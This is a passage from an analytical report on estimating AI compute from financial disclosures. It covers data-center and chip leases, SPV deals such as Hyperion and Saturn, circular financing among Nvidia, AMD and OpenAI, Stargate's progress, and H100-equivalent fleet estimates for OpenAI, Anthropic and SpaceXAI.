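The note gives little detail on timing. Meta's leases cover data centers, space in other companies' data centers and some network infrastructure. They begin at various dates up to 2036 and run from just over a year to 30 years. Meta was more specific about the July leases, which begin in 2027 and 2028 and last 18 to 20 years, according to BTW Media (2026).

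Meta also lists $237.7 billion of other contracts that it can't cancel, mostly for cloud capacity, servers and other equipment. An analyst who adds these to other companies' leases may count some data centers twice. If a neocloud rents a building to serve Meta, the neocloud reports the lease on the building and Meta reports the contract for the computing. Some of the capacity may never reach Meta, which has agreed to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity over five years but will buy less if the provider finds other customers.

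### Hyperion

Hyperion is a $27 billion data center campus that Meta is developing in northeast Louisiana. Its financing became a model for later deals. The private credit firm Blue Owl Capital owns 80% of the project and Meta owns 20%, according to *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new investment* (Goldman, 2025). Meta runs the campus and rents it from their joint venture.

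A special purpose vehicle called Beignet sold bonds in October 2025 to pay for construction. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them. S&P rated the bonds A+ because Meta backed them, but they yielded 6.58%, closer to what riskier borrowers pay. According to Shin's *The growing financial risks from this AI boom*, they mature in about 24 years.

Meta committed for a much shorter time. Its filings, which Moody's reproduces, describe leases that begin in 2029 with an initial term of four years and payments of about $12.3 billion. Meta can renew them for up to 20 years in total. If Meta does not renew in 2033, the bondholders could, without further protection, be left with an enormous specialized building and no tenant.

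Meta therefore gave a residual value guarantee, which covers the first 16 years of operations. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed threshold, Meta pays the difference, provided certain other conditions are met. The threshold starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. For example, if it had fallen to $25 billion when Meta left and the campus was worth $15 billion, Meta would owe $10 billion.

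Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee. It has to record one only if it considers a payment probable, and a payment can't be probable unless the lease will probably end. The rent after the first four years counts only if renewal is "reasonably certain", which Moody's takes to mean a chance of more than 70%. If Meta put the chance of renewal at 60%, it could leave out both the later rent and the guarantee, even though it will either renew and pay more rent, or leave and perhaps owe money under the guarantee. Twenty years at the initial rent would cost $61.5 billion, five times the amount in the note.

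Little of this spending will appear in Meta's capex, because the joint venture pays for construction. Meta described the leases as operating leases in its filing for September 2025, so its capex will also exclude the rent, about $3.1 billion a year. But if Meta buys the servers itself, as Moody's expects hyperscalers to do, its capex will include their full cost. At Epoch AI's rates of $12 billion per gigawatt for construction and $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks, $27 billion would build a site with 2.25 gigawatts of IT power, and equipping it would cost another $58.5 billion.

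With a structure like this, an outside estimator loses track of the building's cost and may misidentify the owner. But lenders want to know what they are financing, so the documents written for them can be more informative than the tenant's accounts. In April 2026 the rating agency KBRA (2026) published a notice about $14 billion of notes that would finance a campus in Washtenaw County, Michigan. The issuer was a special-purpose entity called RD Michigan Property Owner I LLC, a name that doesn't identify the tenant, but KBRA named Oracle as the tenant of the whole campus. It also gave the campus's capacity as 974 MW and listed four buildings, one called Core and three called Compute.

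The notice gives a capacity and a tenant before most of the equipment could be visible from above. However, if 974 MW is the site's total power, a peak PUE of 1.4 would leave only 696 MW for the computers. The tenant, Oracle, also rents out much of its capacity, to OpenAI among others, so the lease doesn't establish whose models will run there.

### Leasing the chips

Other vehicles buy the chips and lease them out. An early example was a $20 billion vehicle that the investment firm Valor Equity Partners was raising for xAI in October 2025. IBTimes UK's *Musk's Net Worth Nears $500B Again as xAI Eyes $20 Billion Nvidia-Chip Deal* describes a plan to buy Nvidia chips for Colossus 2 with $12.5 billion of debt and the rest in equity. xAI would lease the chips for several years and could then buy them. The vehicle did not pay for anything else at the site, such as the power supply.

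SpaceX, which later absorbed xAI, reported debt of about $23 billion at the end of 2025, up from $14 billion a year earlier. The Information tied the increase to a $4.5 billion lease deal with Valor, according to the summary in Ben's Bites' *Draft IPO prospectus* (2026). If that lease was part of the $20 billion plan, less than a quarter of the plan appeared in SpaceX's accounts by the end of 2025, and an analyst who converted the whole $20 billion into chips in October would have counted most of them too early.

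In June 2026 the large investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged about $35 billion to buy TPUs for Anthropic. Anthropic had no credit rating and could not have borrowed that much from banks, according to The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*, which draws on the Financial Times. A special purpose vehicle buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic. An arm of Apollo put in $800 million of equity, which in effect makes it the owner, according to 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, which draws on Bloomberg's coverage. The rest is debt, and Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of it, much as Meta supports Hyperion's bonds.

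The published figures for this deal don't fit together easily. The Financial Times gave about one gigawatt of hardware and roughly one million TPUs. At the rates Epoch AI uses for TPUv7s at Lake Mariner, 1,672 watts and 2.33 H100e per chip, the two figures lead to different amounts of compute:

- One gigawatt of IT power: 598,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e
- One million chips: 2.3 million H100e, which would need 1.67 gigawatts

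The gigawatt may cover only the power the chips draw, not the rest of the servers, or some of the chips may be a later model. Price is an even worse guide to the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays Broadcom $12,000 per TPUv7, and dividing $35 billion by that figure would give 2.9 million chips. But the vehicle is paying for complete hardware and for the sellers' profits.

The chips also did not all arrive in June. The vehicle draws the borrowed money in stages, and The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal* reports that this led some investors to decline to take part.

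On October 26, 2026, SpaceX disclosed a larger deal for itself, a $40 billion lease of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players* (Miller, 2026) describes the lease from the company's filing. A special purpose vehicle buys the chips in batches and leases each batch to SpaceX for about five years, starting in the first half of 2027. Each rent payment is 5% of the batch's cost plus interest on the outstanding balance. SpaceX pays quarterly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal but worry the collateral*, so twenty payments would repay the full cost of a batch in five years.

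By December news organizations had named the issuer as Saturn Funding Trust. UA.News' *SpaceX raises $44B for Nvidia chips through SPV* (2026) relays CNBC's report of a $44 billion package, including $40.2 billion of securities. KBRA gave the notes a preliminary rating of A-, and Moody's gave the senior ones A3. The Financial Times reported $43 billion in an article republished in Spanish as El Cronista's *El sueño espacial de Musk choca con sus prestamistas*. The most useful figure for estimating compute is the value of the chips. 聯合新聞網's *SpaceX發債320億美元買輝達晶片 銀行先設防* reports it as about $47.3 billion, with the first delivery in January 2027.

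$47.3 billion would buy 1.8 gigawatts of equipment at Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks, or 1.35 gigawatts at the $35 billion per gigawatt reported for Anthropic's TPUs. Either amount would exceed the IT power of Colossus 2, which is a little over 0.9 gigawatts by Epoch AI's figures. But none of this equipment could have been running when the lenders bought the notes.

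An estimator can learn the chip model, cost, delivery date and even location from the Saturn documents. Moody's reports that the chips will go into American data centers that SpaceX operates and mostly owns. The location mattered to lenders because they could not reclaim chips in orbit if SpaceX stopped paying, and SpaceX also plans to put data centers there.

Analysts could still double count the chips despite these documents. Nvidia will report the sale, the vehicle will own the chips, and SpaceX will report the lease. If SpaceX rents some of them out, as it already does with capacity at Colossus, its customer may report a contract for the same chips. Epoch AI would assign the chips to SpaceX because it counts them by who controls them, while an analyst who went by legal title would assign them to a trust that runs no data centers.

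Lenders evidently see real risk in such plans, but they have still financed them. The largest group of Saturn notes yielded about 8.26%, compared with an average of 5.95% for investment-grade American bonds. Anthropic's vehicle pays 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom guarantees and 8.5% on the junior notes, which Broadcom does not guarantee. Lenders' willingness to provide the money fits the argument in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier AI compute.

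### Hidden or deferred debt

Critics say that these arrangements conceal how much the companies owe. Shin, citing Hyperion as an example, argues that moving risks off balance sheets ignores a lesson of the 2008 financial crisis. 9fin calculates that a group including the hyperscalers, Nvidia and SpaceX owes $3.5 trillion, counting purchase commitments as well as leases, and that $2.7 trillion of this is off their balance sheets.

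David Gonzales, one of the Moody's analysts who counted the $662 billion in leases, told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center build-out*, that the companies had not avoided a liability "through structuring". They had not yet received what they agreed to rent, and the liability would appear when they did. Moody's could add up the leases because every company had disclosed them.

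His reply is convincing for ordinary uncommenced leases, and largely for the Saturn deal too. The trust's notes may never appear on SpaceX's balance sheet, but KBRA expects SpaceX to recognize its lease obligations once the leases begin. SpaceX's earlier deal with Valor apparently became part of its reported debt this way. SpaceX must also keep paying even if the chips break or become obsolete.

The critics have a better case on Hyperion. The liability that Meta records in 2029 could leave out both 16 years of possible rent and the guarantee. Meta has disclosed the terms of both, but Moody's points out that Meta need not publish an updated estimate of what the guarantee might cost, even if the campus loses much of its value. Moody's may add an amount of its own when it calculates Meta's debt.

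A bigger problem for estimating compute is that the disclosures contain so little detail. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet's uncommenced leases rose from $23.9 billion to $42.6 billion. Alphabet said they were mainly for data centers, would begin between 2025 and 2031, and would last one to 25 years. The total also included a purchase option that Alphabet expected to exercise. Although the figure is useful to creditors, an analyst can't determine from it how many data centers Alphabet added or when they will open.

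### From lease payments to chips

It is hard to estimate compute from lease totals because the payments may cover a building for 20 years or chips for five. Hyperion and Saturn offer a way to estimate the size of the difference.

Hyperion's rent of $3.1 billion a year for 2.25 gigawatts works out to about $1.4 billion per gigawatt each year for a building without chips. Epoch AI puts the cost of servers and networks, including chips, at $26 billion per gigawatt. If the lessee repays 5% of that each quarter, plus 8% annual interest on the outstanding balance, interest adds 21%, bringing the total to about $31.5 billion per gigawatt over five years. The table shows how much capacity $10 billion of lease payments would represent under these assumptions.

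| What the lease covers | Length | Payments per gigawatt | Capacity for $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building without chips | 4 years | $5.5 billion | 1.8 GW |
| Building without chips | 20 years | $27.3 billion | 0.4 GW |
| Chips without a building | 5 years | $31.5 billion | 0.3 GW |

The first two rows could describe the same building. If Meta had leased Hyperion for 20 years at the same rent, it would report five times as much, though the campus would hold the same number of chips. A rising lease total can therefore reflect longer contracts as well as more capacity.

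Applying the first row to all of Meta's $279 billion would give 51 gigawatts of buildings, and applying the second would give about 10. The higher figure is not believable, because Meta's entire 2026 capex would buy servers for about 5.6 gigawatts at most. Most of the money must be for leases much longer than Hyperion's initial term, or for things that cost more per gigawatt.

The July leases allow a better estimate because Meta gave their length. If they are all for buildings and the rent is similar to Hyperion's, $68 billion over 18 to 20 years would pay for 2.5 to 2.8 gigawatts. Meta would need to spend another $65 to $72 billion on servers and networks to fill the buildings. Unless it leases that equipment too, the spending should start to appear in its capex around 2027 and 2028, when the leases begin.

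## Circular deals and announced gigawatts since 2025

Chip sellers provide some of the money that their customers spend on leases and chips. In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer, lends to it or guarantees its debts, and the customer then buys the supplier's products. City AM's *Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount* describes the simplest form, in which Nvidia buys shares in a company that spends the money on Nvidia hardware.

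Circular deals have little effect on a count of chips. If Nvidia ships 100,000 GPUs to a neocloud it partly owns, those GPUs exist no matter who paid for them. Forecasts are less reliable because they depend on customers' promises to buy, and some customers could not keep those promises without the supplier's money.

### Nvidia, AMD and their customers

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, with Nvidia investing up to $100 billion. Nvidia (2025) listed the partnership among the highlights of its quarterly results that November. Two weeks later, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the partnership was still at the letter-of-intent stage (Roytburg, 2025).

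Even the full $100 billion would have paid for less than 40% of the servers and networks, at Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt. By August 2026, Nvidia had announced investments of nearly $50 billion in all the leading AI laboratories combined (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*), so OpenAI's share was less than half the original maximum. An analyst who added 10 gigawatts of GB200s to OpenAI's compute in 2025 would have credited it with 12 million H100e, more than half of all AI compute sold worldwide by the end of that year.

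In October 2025 AMD granted OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, as an incentive to deploy its chips. OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of them, starting in the second half of 2026. It earns the warrants in stages, as it deploys more chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets. The warrants work like a discount, which American accounting rules generally require a supplier to deduct from its revenue. Dividing AMD's revenue by the invoice price of a chip would therefore undercount the chips sold.

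Nvidia has also promised to rent capacity that its customers can't sell. CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025 that Nvidia would buy any capacity left over from other customers until April 2032, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. By July 26, 2026, Nvidia had $36 billion of commitments to rent hardware from AI cloud companies that buy it from Nvidia, according to its quarterly filing. These companies can take the capacity back whenever someone else will pay more. Nvidia's commitment shrinks as others use the capacity, and Nvidia may receive a share of what they pay.

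The total fell to $32 billion by October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. Nvidia's July filing showed no payments due before its next fiscal year, so probably either other customers took some of the capacity or Nvidia changed the contracts. Either way, the chips are in the count, but outsiders can't easily tell who now uses them.

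Nvidia uses some of the computing power it rents for its own work. As of July, it had committed to spend $29 billion on cloud services for developing its AI models and self-driving software. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's cloud unit mostly uses compute that Nvidia sold and then rented back. An analyst who assumed that all of a neocloud's chips were available to OpenAI or Anthropic would overestimate those developers' compute.

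Nvidia can also earn revenue from chip rentals without selling a new chip. Kress said of the revenue-sharing deals that "we get paid twice", once for the hardware and again from the rent. If Nvidia records the second payment as data center revenue, an analyst has to subtract it before dividing by the price of a chip. Epoch AI's allowance of 1 to 5% for software and cloud services would be too small if these payments grew faster than hardware sales.

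### The guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus

The largest guarantee so far is for a campus in Pike County, Ohio. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first 4.25 gigawatts. SB Energy will build the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The Japanese investor SoftBank owns a majority of SB Energy, and OpenAI also owns a stake.

*Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026) describes the terms from Nvidia's filing. If OpenAI defaults, SB Energy can look for another tenant or sell the site, and Nvidia covers any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum, much as Meta would at Hyperion. OpenAI would have to reimburse Nvidia, but might not have the money to do so after defaulting.

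Each guarantee takes effect only when its building is ready. The first of the nine buildings should be ready in Nvidia's fiscal 2029, which ends in January 2029. By November 2026 Nvidia had made no payments on its guarantees, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026).

Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, emphasizes that Nvidia is backing the value of the data centers and not OpenAI's rent. The difference matters less than it may seem, because the cap is about $25 billion per gigawatt, twice Epoch AI's figure for construction cost and close to the $27 billion that 20 years of rent would cost at Hyperion's rate. According to Nvidia's filing, the guarantees cover defined portions of lease and power payments.

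In return, OpenAI will fill the buildings almost entirely with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that one generation of hardware for 4.25 gigawatts would be about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 to $200 billion. That is $35 to $47 billion per gigawatt, well above Epoch AI's older figure of $26 billion for servers and networks, so an analyst who divided these sales by the older figure would overestimate the capacity. Nvidia also expects to replace the chips several times over the 20 years. Two generations could bring it $300 to $400 billion without adding to the site's 4.25 gigawatts.

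None of this adds to OpenAI's compute before 2028. The $105 billion is the most Nvidia could owe if things went badly, and it doesn't pay for any chips.

### Do the deals inflate demand?

Critics argue that circular deals make demand look stronger than it is. Fortune (2026) calls the Ohio campus a test of whether AI can earn enough outside revenue to justify spending that the industry finances itself. If it can't, customers could lose their suppliers' support and cancel orders, and forecasts based on those orders would be too high.

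Investors reacted badly to an earlier version of the Ohio deal. In July, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) described a $250 billion guarantee, along with $350 billion of financing for chips. Nvidia's shares fell by about 5%, and one investor calculated that the annual cost of insuring its debt for five years had risen from 0.40% to 0.82%. Nvidia then reduced the initial guarantee to $105 billion.

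The venture investor Tunguz (2026) argues that Nvidia extended its payment terms to fund data center customers other than hyperscalers. Between the first and second quarters of fiscal 2027, Nvidia's revenue from hyperscalers grew by 13%, while its revenue from other data center customers grew by 25%. Its average wait for payment rose from 45 to 60 days. Nvidia's filing only partly supports Tunguz's argument, because the longest terms, from 90 days to a year, are for customers with investment-grade credit, and many startups and neoclouds would not qualify.

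Nvidia rejects the term "circular financing", arguing that OpenAI will pay the rent. Kress adds that independent lenders assess every neocloud deal for themselves, and that a shortage of compute, not of customers, limits the AI laboratories' growth. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in August that demand was growing much faster than the 70% revenue growth Nvidia had forecast for the next fiscal year, and that supply was the constraint. If he was right, Nvidia could have sold the same chips to someone else, and its financing mainly affected who received them.

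When talks to expand the Abilene campus broke down, Nvidia reportedly gave the developer Crusoe a $150 million deposit to help ensure that the extra buildings would use its chips and not AMD's, according to *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled* (Tom's Hardware). The deposit could change which chips the buildings use without creating demand for the buildings.

By a rough calculation, Nvidia's investments in private companies could have directly paid for at most 17% of its revenue in the first half of fiscal 2027. It added a net $31 billion to its stakes in those companies, compared with less than $1 billion a year earlier, while its revenue was $178 billion. The 17% figure assumes that every dollar invested came back as an order for chips.

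The share that depends on Nvidia's support could be larger, because a stake or guarantee can help a customer borrow several times as much from others. ANI's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* puts the market value of Nvidia's investments at $109.7 billion in October 2026, but this is a poor measure of its support because it includes gains in share prices as well as money Nvidia paid.

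The critics' argument is therefore a weak objection to estimates of how many chips Nvidia has sold so far, but a much stronger one to forecasts for 2028 and later. Nvidia warned in its annual report that customers with less capital might struggle to finance large projects, which could delay or shrink their deployments.

### One gigawatt in five sets of figures

Even when every party keeps its promises, the same capacity can appear in several companies' accounts. Suppose a developer rents one gigawatt of IT power from a cloud company, which leases the building from a builder and buys the chips from a supplier. In the table's example, the developer pays $10 billion a year for five years, and the cloud company pays rent at Hyperion's rate for 15 years. The builder borrows most of the $12 billion construction cost, and $20 billion of the $26 billion for servers and networks goes to the chip supplier.

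| Company | What it reports | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Commitment to buy computing | $50 billion |
| Cloud company | Backlog (revenue under contract but not yet earned) | $50 billion |
| Cloud company | Uncommenced lease on the building | $21 billion |
| Builder | Construction debt | $10 billion |
| Chip supplier | Revenue from chips and networking | $20 billion |

The entries add up to $151 billion, about four times the $38 billion that the gigawatt costs to build and equip. The first two rows record the same contract, once for each party. If the developer, cloud company, builder and chip supplier each announced the gigawatt in a press release, an analyst who added up the announcements would count four gigawatts.

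Morgan Stanley's total of $1.7 trillion in purchase commitments, which Axios reported, probably contains a similar overlap. It includes both hyperscalers' orders for chips and Nvidia's orders for parts. The memory in a GPU that Microsoft has ordered could therefore be counted twice, once in the price of the GPU and again in Nvidia's contract with the memory maker.

OpenAI's announcements overlap too. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, describes the Ohio campus as a 10-gigawatt project. According to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026), the site will have 8 gigawatts of IT power, supplied by 10 gigawatts of new generation. Nvidia's guarantee covers 4.25 gigawatts of that IT power, and those 4.25 gigawatts are also part of the roughly 12 gigawatts of Nvidia compute that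 OpenAI had committed to or planned by August 2026.

Adding chip deals to data center plans can also count the same capacity twice. Nvidia's letter of intent and AMD's agreement were for a combined 16 gigawatts of chips, while Stargate's original target was 10 gigawatts of data centers, which would need chips. The three figures add up to 26 gigawatts, but if some of those chips were to go into Stargate's data centers, the actual total could be as little as 16. An analyst can avoid this by counting at only one point in the chain, such as buildings with power or chips delivered.

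### Stargate's announced and operating capacity

OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate in January 2025 as a $500 billion program to build AI data centers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had reached its 10-gigawatt target for the United States years before the 2029 deadline. OpenAI had signed contracts for that much capacity, but it could not have been running it all, because its data centers had only 1.9 gigawatts four months earlier, at the end of 2025. It had added 3 gigawatts of the contracted capacity in the previous 90 days, including 2 from Amazon, which was not one of the original partners.

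A contract is an early stage in a data center's development. The table shows the usual stages and how far Stargate had progressed.

| Stage | Typical evidence | Stargate's progress |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Press release or letter of intent | Target of 10 GW by 2029 |
| Contracted | Signed lease or cloud contract | 10 GW by April 2026, according to OpenAI |
| Under construction | Satellite images and building permits | Several campuses, including sites in Texas and New Mexico |
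| Powered | Substations, generators and handover of buildings | 618 MW delivered at Abilene by September 2026 |
| In use | Company statements or thermal images | 200 MW at Abilene in April 2026 |

The 618 MW at Abilene is about 6% of OpenAI's 10 gigawatts. If the 10 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads, the comparable figure for the six Abilene buildings is about 882 MW, or 9%. Parts of other Stargate sites may also have started, and OpenAI rents capacity outside the program, so these percentages don't measure its total compute.

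Two other campuses remain unfinished. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that a site still under construction in September 2026 will not reach 5.1 million H100e until the end of 2028. In Shackelford County, Texas, the developer Vantage had construction well underway by October, but the campus's power supplier held a permit for only 709 MW of gas engines, less than half of what the site needs. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Texas approved 2,582 MW in November. The supplier still has to install 620 engines.

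Companies can also cancel a project before it reaches the next stage. Oracle and OpenAI had discussed expanding Abilene from 1.2 to about 2 gigawatts but had dropped the plan by March 2026. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* quotes OpenAI's Sachin Katti as saying the company had put the extra capacity in other locations. An analyst who added those locations without removing the 0.8 gigawatts from Abilene would count the capacity twice.

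Press reports about the cancellation were inconsistent. LeMagIT's *IA américaine* said OpenAI and Oracle were also abandoning the six buildings already under construction. But Oracle had delivered four of the six by September, so the report was wrong at least about Oracle's role.

Abilene gives some idea of how long the remaining stages take. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, Crusoe applied for the permit for its gas plant there five months before the Stargate announcement. About two years after that application, Oracle had delivered six buildings.

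## Compute used by OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI: the estimates of 2026

Contracts and unfinished campuses indicate roughly how much compute a developer will have in later years. To estimate what it can use on a given date, analysts need figures for its whole fleet, and few existed before 2026. By spring 2026, OpenAI had published its power capacity for three year-ends, a leaked OpenAI memo had given a figure for Anthropic's, and SpaceX had filed its prospectus. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published on September 9, used such disclosures and press reports to estimate the compute of five developers. The table shows the three that don't belong to a hyperscaler.

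| Developer | H100e, end of 2024 | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of its power |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 | SpaceX's chip counts |

Together the three companies had about 3.6 million H100e at the end of 2025. That was 22% of the compute running worldwide if chips took one quarter to install, and 30% if they took two quarters.

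### OpenAI's power capacity

Epoch AI starts from OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts and allows for three uncertainties. OpenAI rounded the figure, so the true one could be up to 50 MW higher or lower. OpenAI may have meant the power of whole sites, in which case the IT power was only 1.1 to 1.7 gigawatts. OpenAI's own total could also be wrong, by anything from 10% too high to 20% too low in Epoch AI's model. The median estimate is 1,950 MW of IT power, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

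The model then divides this power among Nvidia's chips. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that chips stay in the fleet for years and that the mix added each year resembles what Nvidia was selling about a quarter earlier. Suppose OpenAI added 100 MW in a year when Nvidia sold a million H100s that draw 1,500 watts each and a million A100s that draw 1,000 watts each. The H100s would account for 60% of the power drawn by the chips sold, so the model would estimate that OpenAI added 60 MW of H100s and 40 MW of A100s.

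For the end of 2025, the mix works out at about 890 H100e per megawatt:

- 1,950 MW × 890 H100e per MW = 1.74 million H100e

The same model gives 945 H100e per megawatt for OpenAI's Hoppers and Blackwells alone. The older A100s bring the average down.

Much of the remaining uncertainty concerns the equipment around the servers. Epoch AI's middle value for this equipment adds 14% to a server's power, with a range of 0% to 35%. An H100 could therefore need from 1,275 to 1,721 watts, so the same power could run 14% more chips than the middle value implies, or 16% fewer. The estimate also depends on the deployment lag. If chips took two quarters to reach OpenAI instead of one, fewer of those it added in 2025 were Blackwells, and the same power supported less compute.

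Power tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while compute grew about 17-fold over the two years. Compute grew faster because newer chips do more calculations per watt.

### OpenAI's cloud spending

Analysts can also estimate OpenAI's compute from its cloud bills. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. These are annual totals, and OpenAI was renting far more chips in December than in January, so analysts first have to estimate how fast it was spending at the end of the year.

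If spending rose smoothly at 2.4-fold a year, it had reached an annual rate of about $24.5 billion by the end of December. At $2 per H100e-hour, the rest of the calculation is:

- $24.5 billion ÷ ($2 × 8,760 hours) = 1.40 million H100e

Epoch AI's fuller version of this calculation gives 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. At $24.5 billion a year, that would correspond to a price of about $1.70 an hour. The $16.3 billion total at $2 an hour would give only 930,000, which is closer to OpenAI's average for the year. The assumed price affects the estimate just as much. At $24.5 billion a year, OpenAI would have had 1.9 million H100e if the price were $1.50 an hour and 1.1 million if it were $2.50.

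The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending model gives 506,000 H100e and the power model gives 384,000. Epoch AI relies on the power model because OpenAI disclosed its capacity directly and the spending model needs more assumptions.

The close match for 2025 is good evidence, but the two estimates aren't fully independent. Epoch AI interpreted the 1.9 gigawatts as IT power partly because this fits the spending better. Interpreting it as the power of whole sites would lower the estimate to just over a million H100e.

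Nvidia's annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026 provides a weaker check. Nvidia wrote that "one AI research and deployment company" accounted for a "meaningful amount" of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. This is almost certainly OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Companies often name a customer in their accounts once it reaches 10% of revenue, but Nvidia didn't say this one had. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so 1.74 million for OpenAI would be about 13% of the total. A much smaller figure would be hard to reconcile with Nvidia's wording, but 1.3 million and 2.2 million would both fit.

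### Anthropic and its rival's memo

Anthropic has never published its total power capacity. The best figure for the end of 2025 comes from an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI may not have known the true figure, and it had an interest in how the comparison looked. Epoch AI therefore uses a wide range, from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. The lower end also covers most of the risk that the memo's figure was for the power capacity of whole sites.

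Anthropic's mix of chips differs from OpenAI's, because it also rents Amazon's Trainium2s and Google's TPUs. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2s used about 52% of its power and supplied 754 H100e per megawatt. It treats everything else as one group with 977 H100e per megawatt, since Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips turn out to be about equally efficient. At the median values, the calculation is:

- (0.52 × 754) + (0.48 × 977) = 861 H100e per MW
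- 1,377 MW × 861 = 1.19 million H100e

The chip mix has little effect on the total. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 to 1.11 million H100e. Moving the power figure from the low to the high end of its range nearly doubles the result, so the estimate's accuracy depends mainly on that figure, which is OpenAI's own estimate for a competitor.

### Three-quarters of the power for 42% of the money

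Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 68% as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, a higher ratio than its spending suggests. The press reported that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute that year, 42% as much as OpenAI. Anthropic later reported $7.3 billion for compute and infrastructure in its prospectus, which would raise the spending ratio to 45%.

One possible explanation is that Anthropic's spending came late in the year, so the annual total understates its size in December. Tom's Hardware's figure of $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025 gives this some support, since it leaves about $5 billion for the second. But OpenAI was also growing quickly. Anthropic's filings imply compute expenses of about $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $13.6 billion. That is 56% of the $24.5 billion rate OpenAI had probably reached by the end of December. Late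 growth can therefore explain about half of the gap between 45% and 68%.

Cheaper chips could explain the rest. If Anthropic spent $13.6 billion a year on 1.19 million H100e, each cost about $1.30 per hour, the price SemiAnalysis found for H100s in its August 2025 survey. OpenAI's estimated compute and spending imply about $1.61. Anthropic could plausibly have paid a fifth less than OpenAI because it used many Trainium2s and TPUs, which cost less per unit of compute than Nvidia's chips. An analyst who assumed that Anthropic paid $2 per hour would estimate that it had fewer than 800,000 H100e. The two companies may also define cloud spending or power capacity differently.

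Amazon's Project Rainier sites provide a check that doesn't depend on the memo. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. A site in Mississippi had around 200,000 more, though Anthropic may not have been its only user. Together, these figures suggest that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e in Trainium2s.

If Anthropic had only 42% as much compute as OpenAI, its total would be about 730,000 H100e. Rainier would then account for most or nearly all of it, leaving little for the many TPUs and Nvidia chips that Anthropic also rents. The check therefore supports the memo over a simple comparison of spending, but it can't show whether the total was closer to 1 million or 1.5 million.

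The 1.4-gigawatt estimate is also consistent with what Amazon has said about its chips. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2s would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. If Trainium2s supplied half of Anthropic's capacity, or 0.7 gigawatts, Anthropic was using about 58% of them, which is plausible for by far the largest outside customer.

The growth shown for Anthropic, almost sixfold in 2025, is less certain than either of its totals. There is no power figure for 2024, so Epoch AI estimated that year from spending. It took an annual rate of $3.58 billion at the end of December and a price of $1.95 per H100e-hour:

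- $3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) = 209,000 H100e

If Anthropic was already paying much less than $1.95, it had more compute in 2024 than the table shows, and its compute grew more slowly in 2025.

### Inference on cloud partners' platforms

Customers can also use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the cloud services of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and the chips used to serve those customers may or may not belong in the developer's total.

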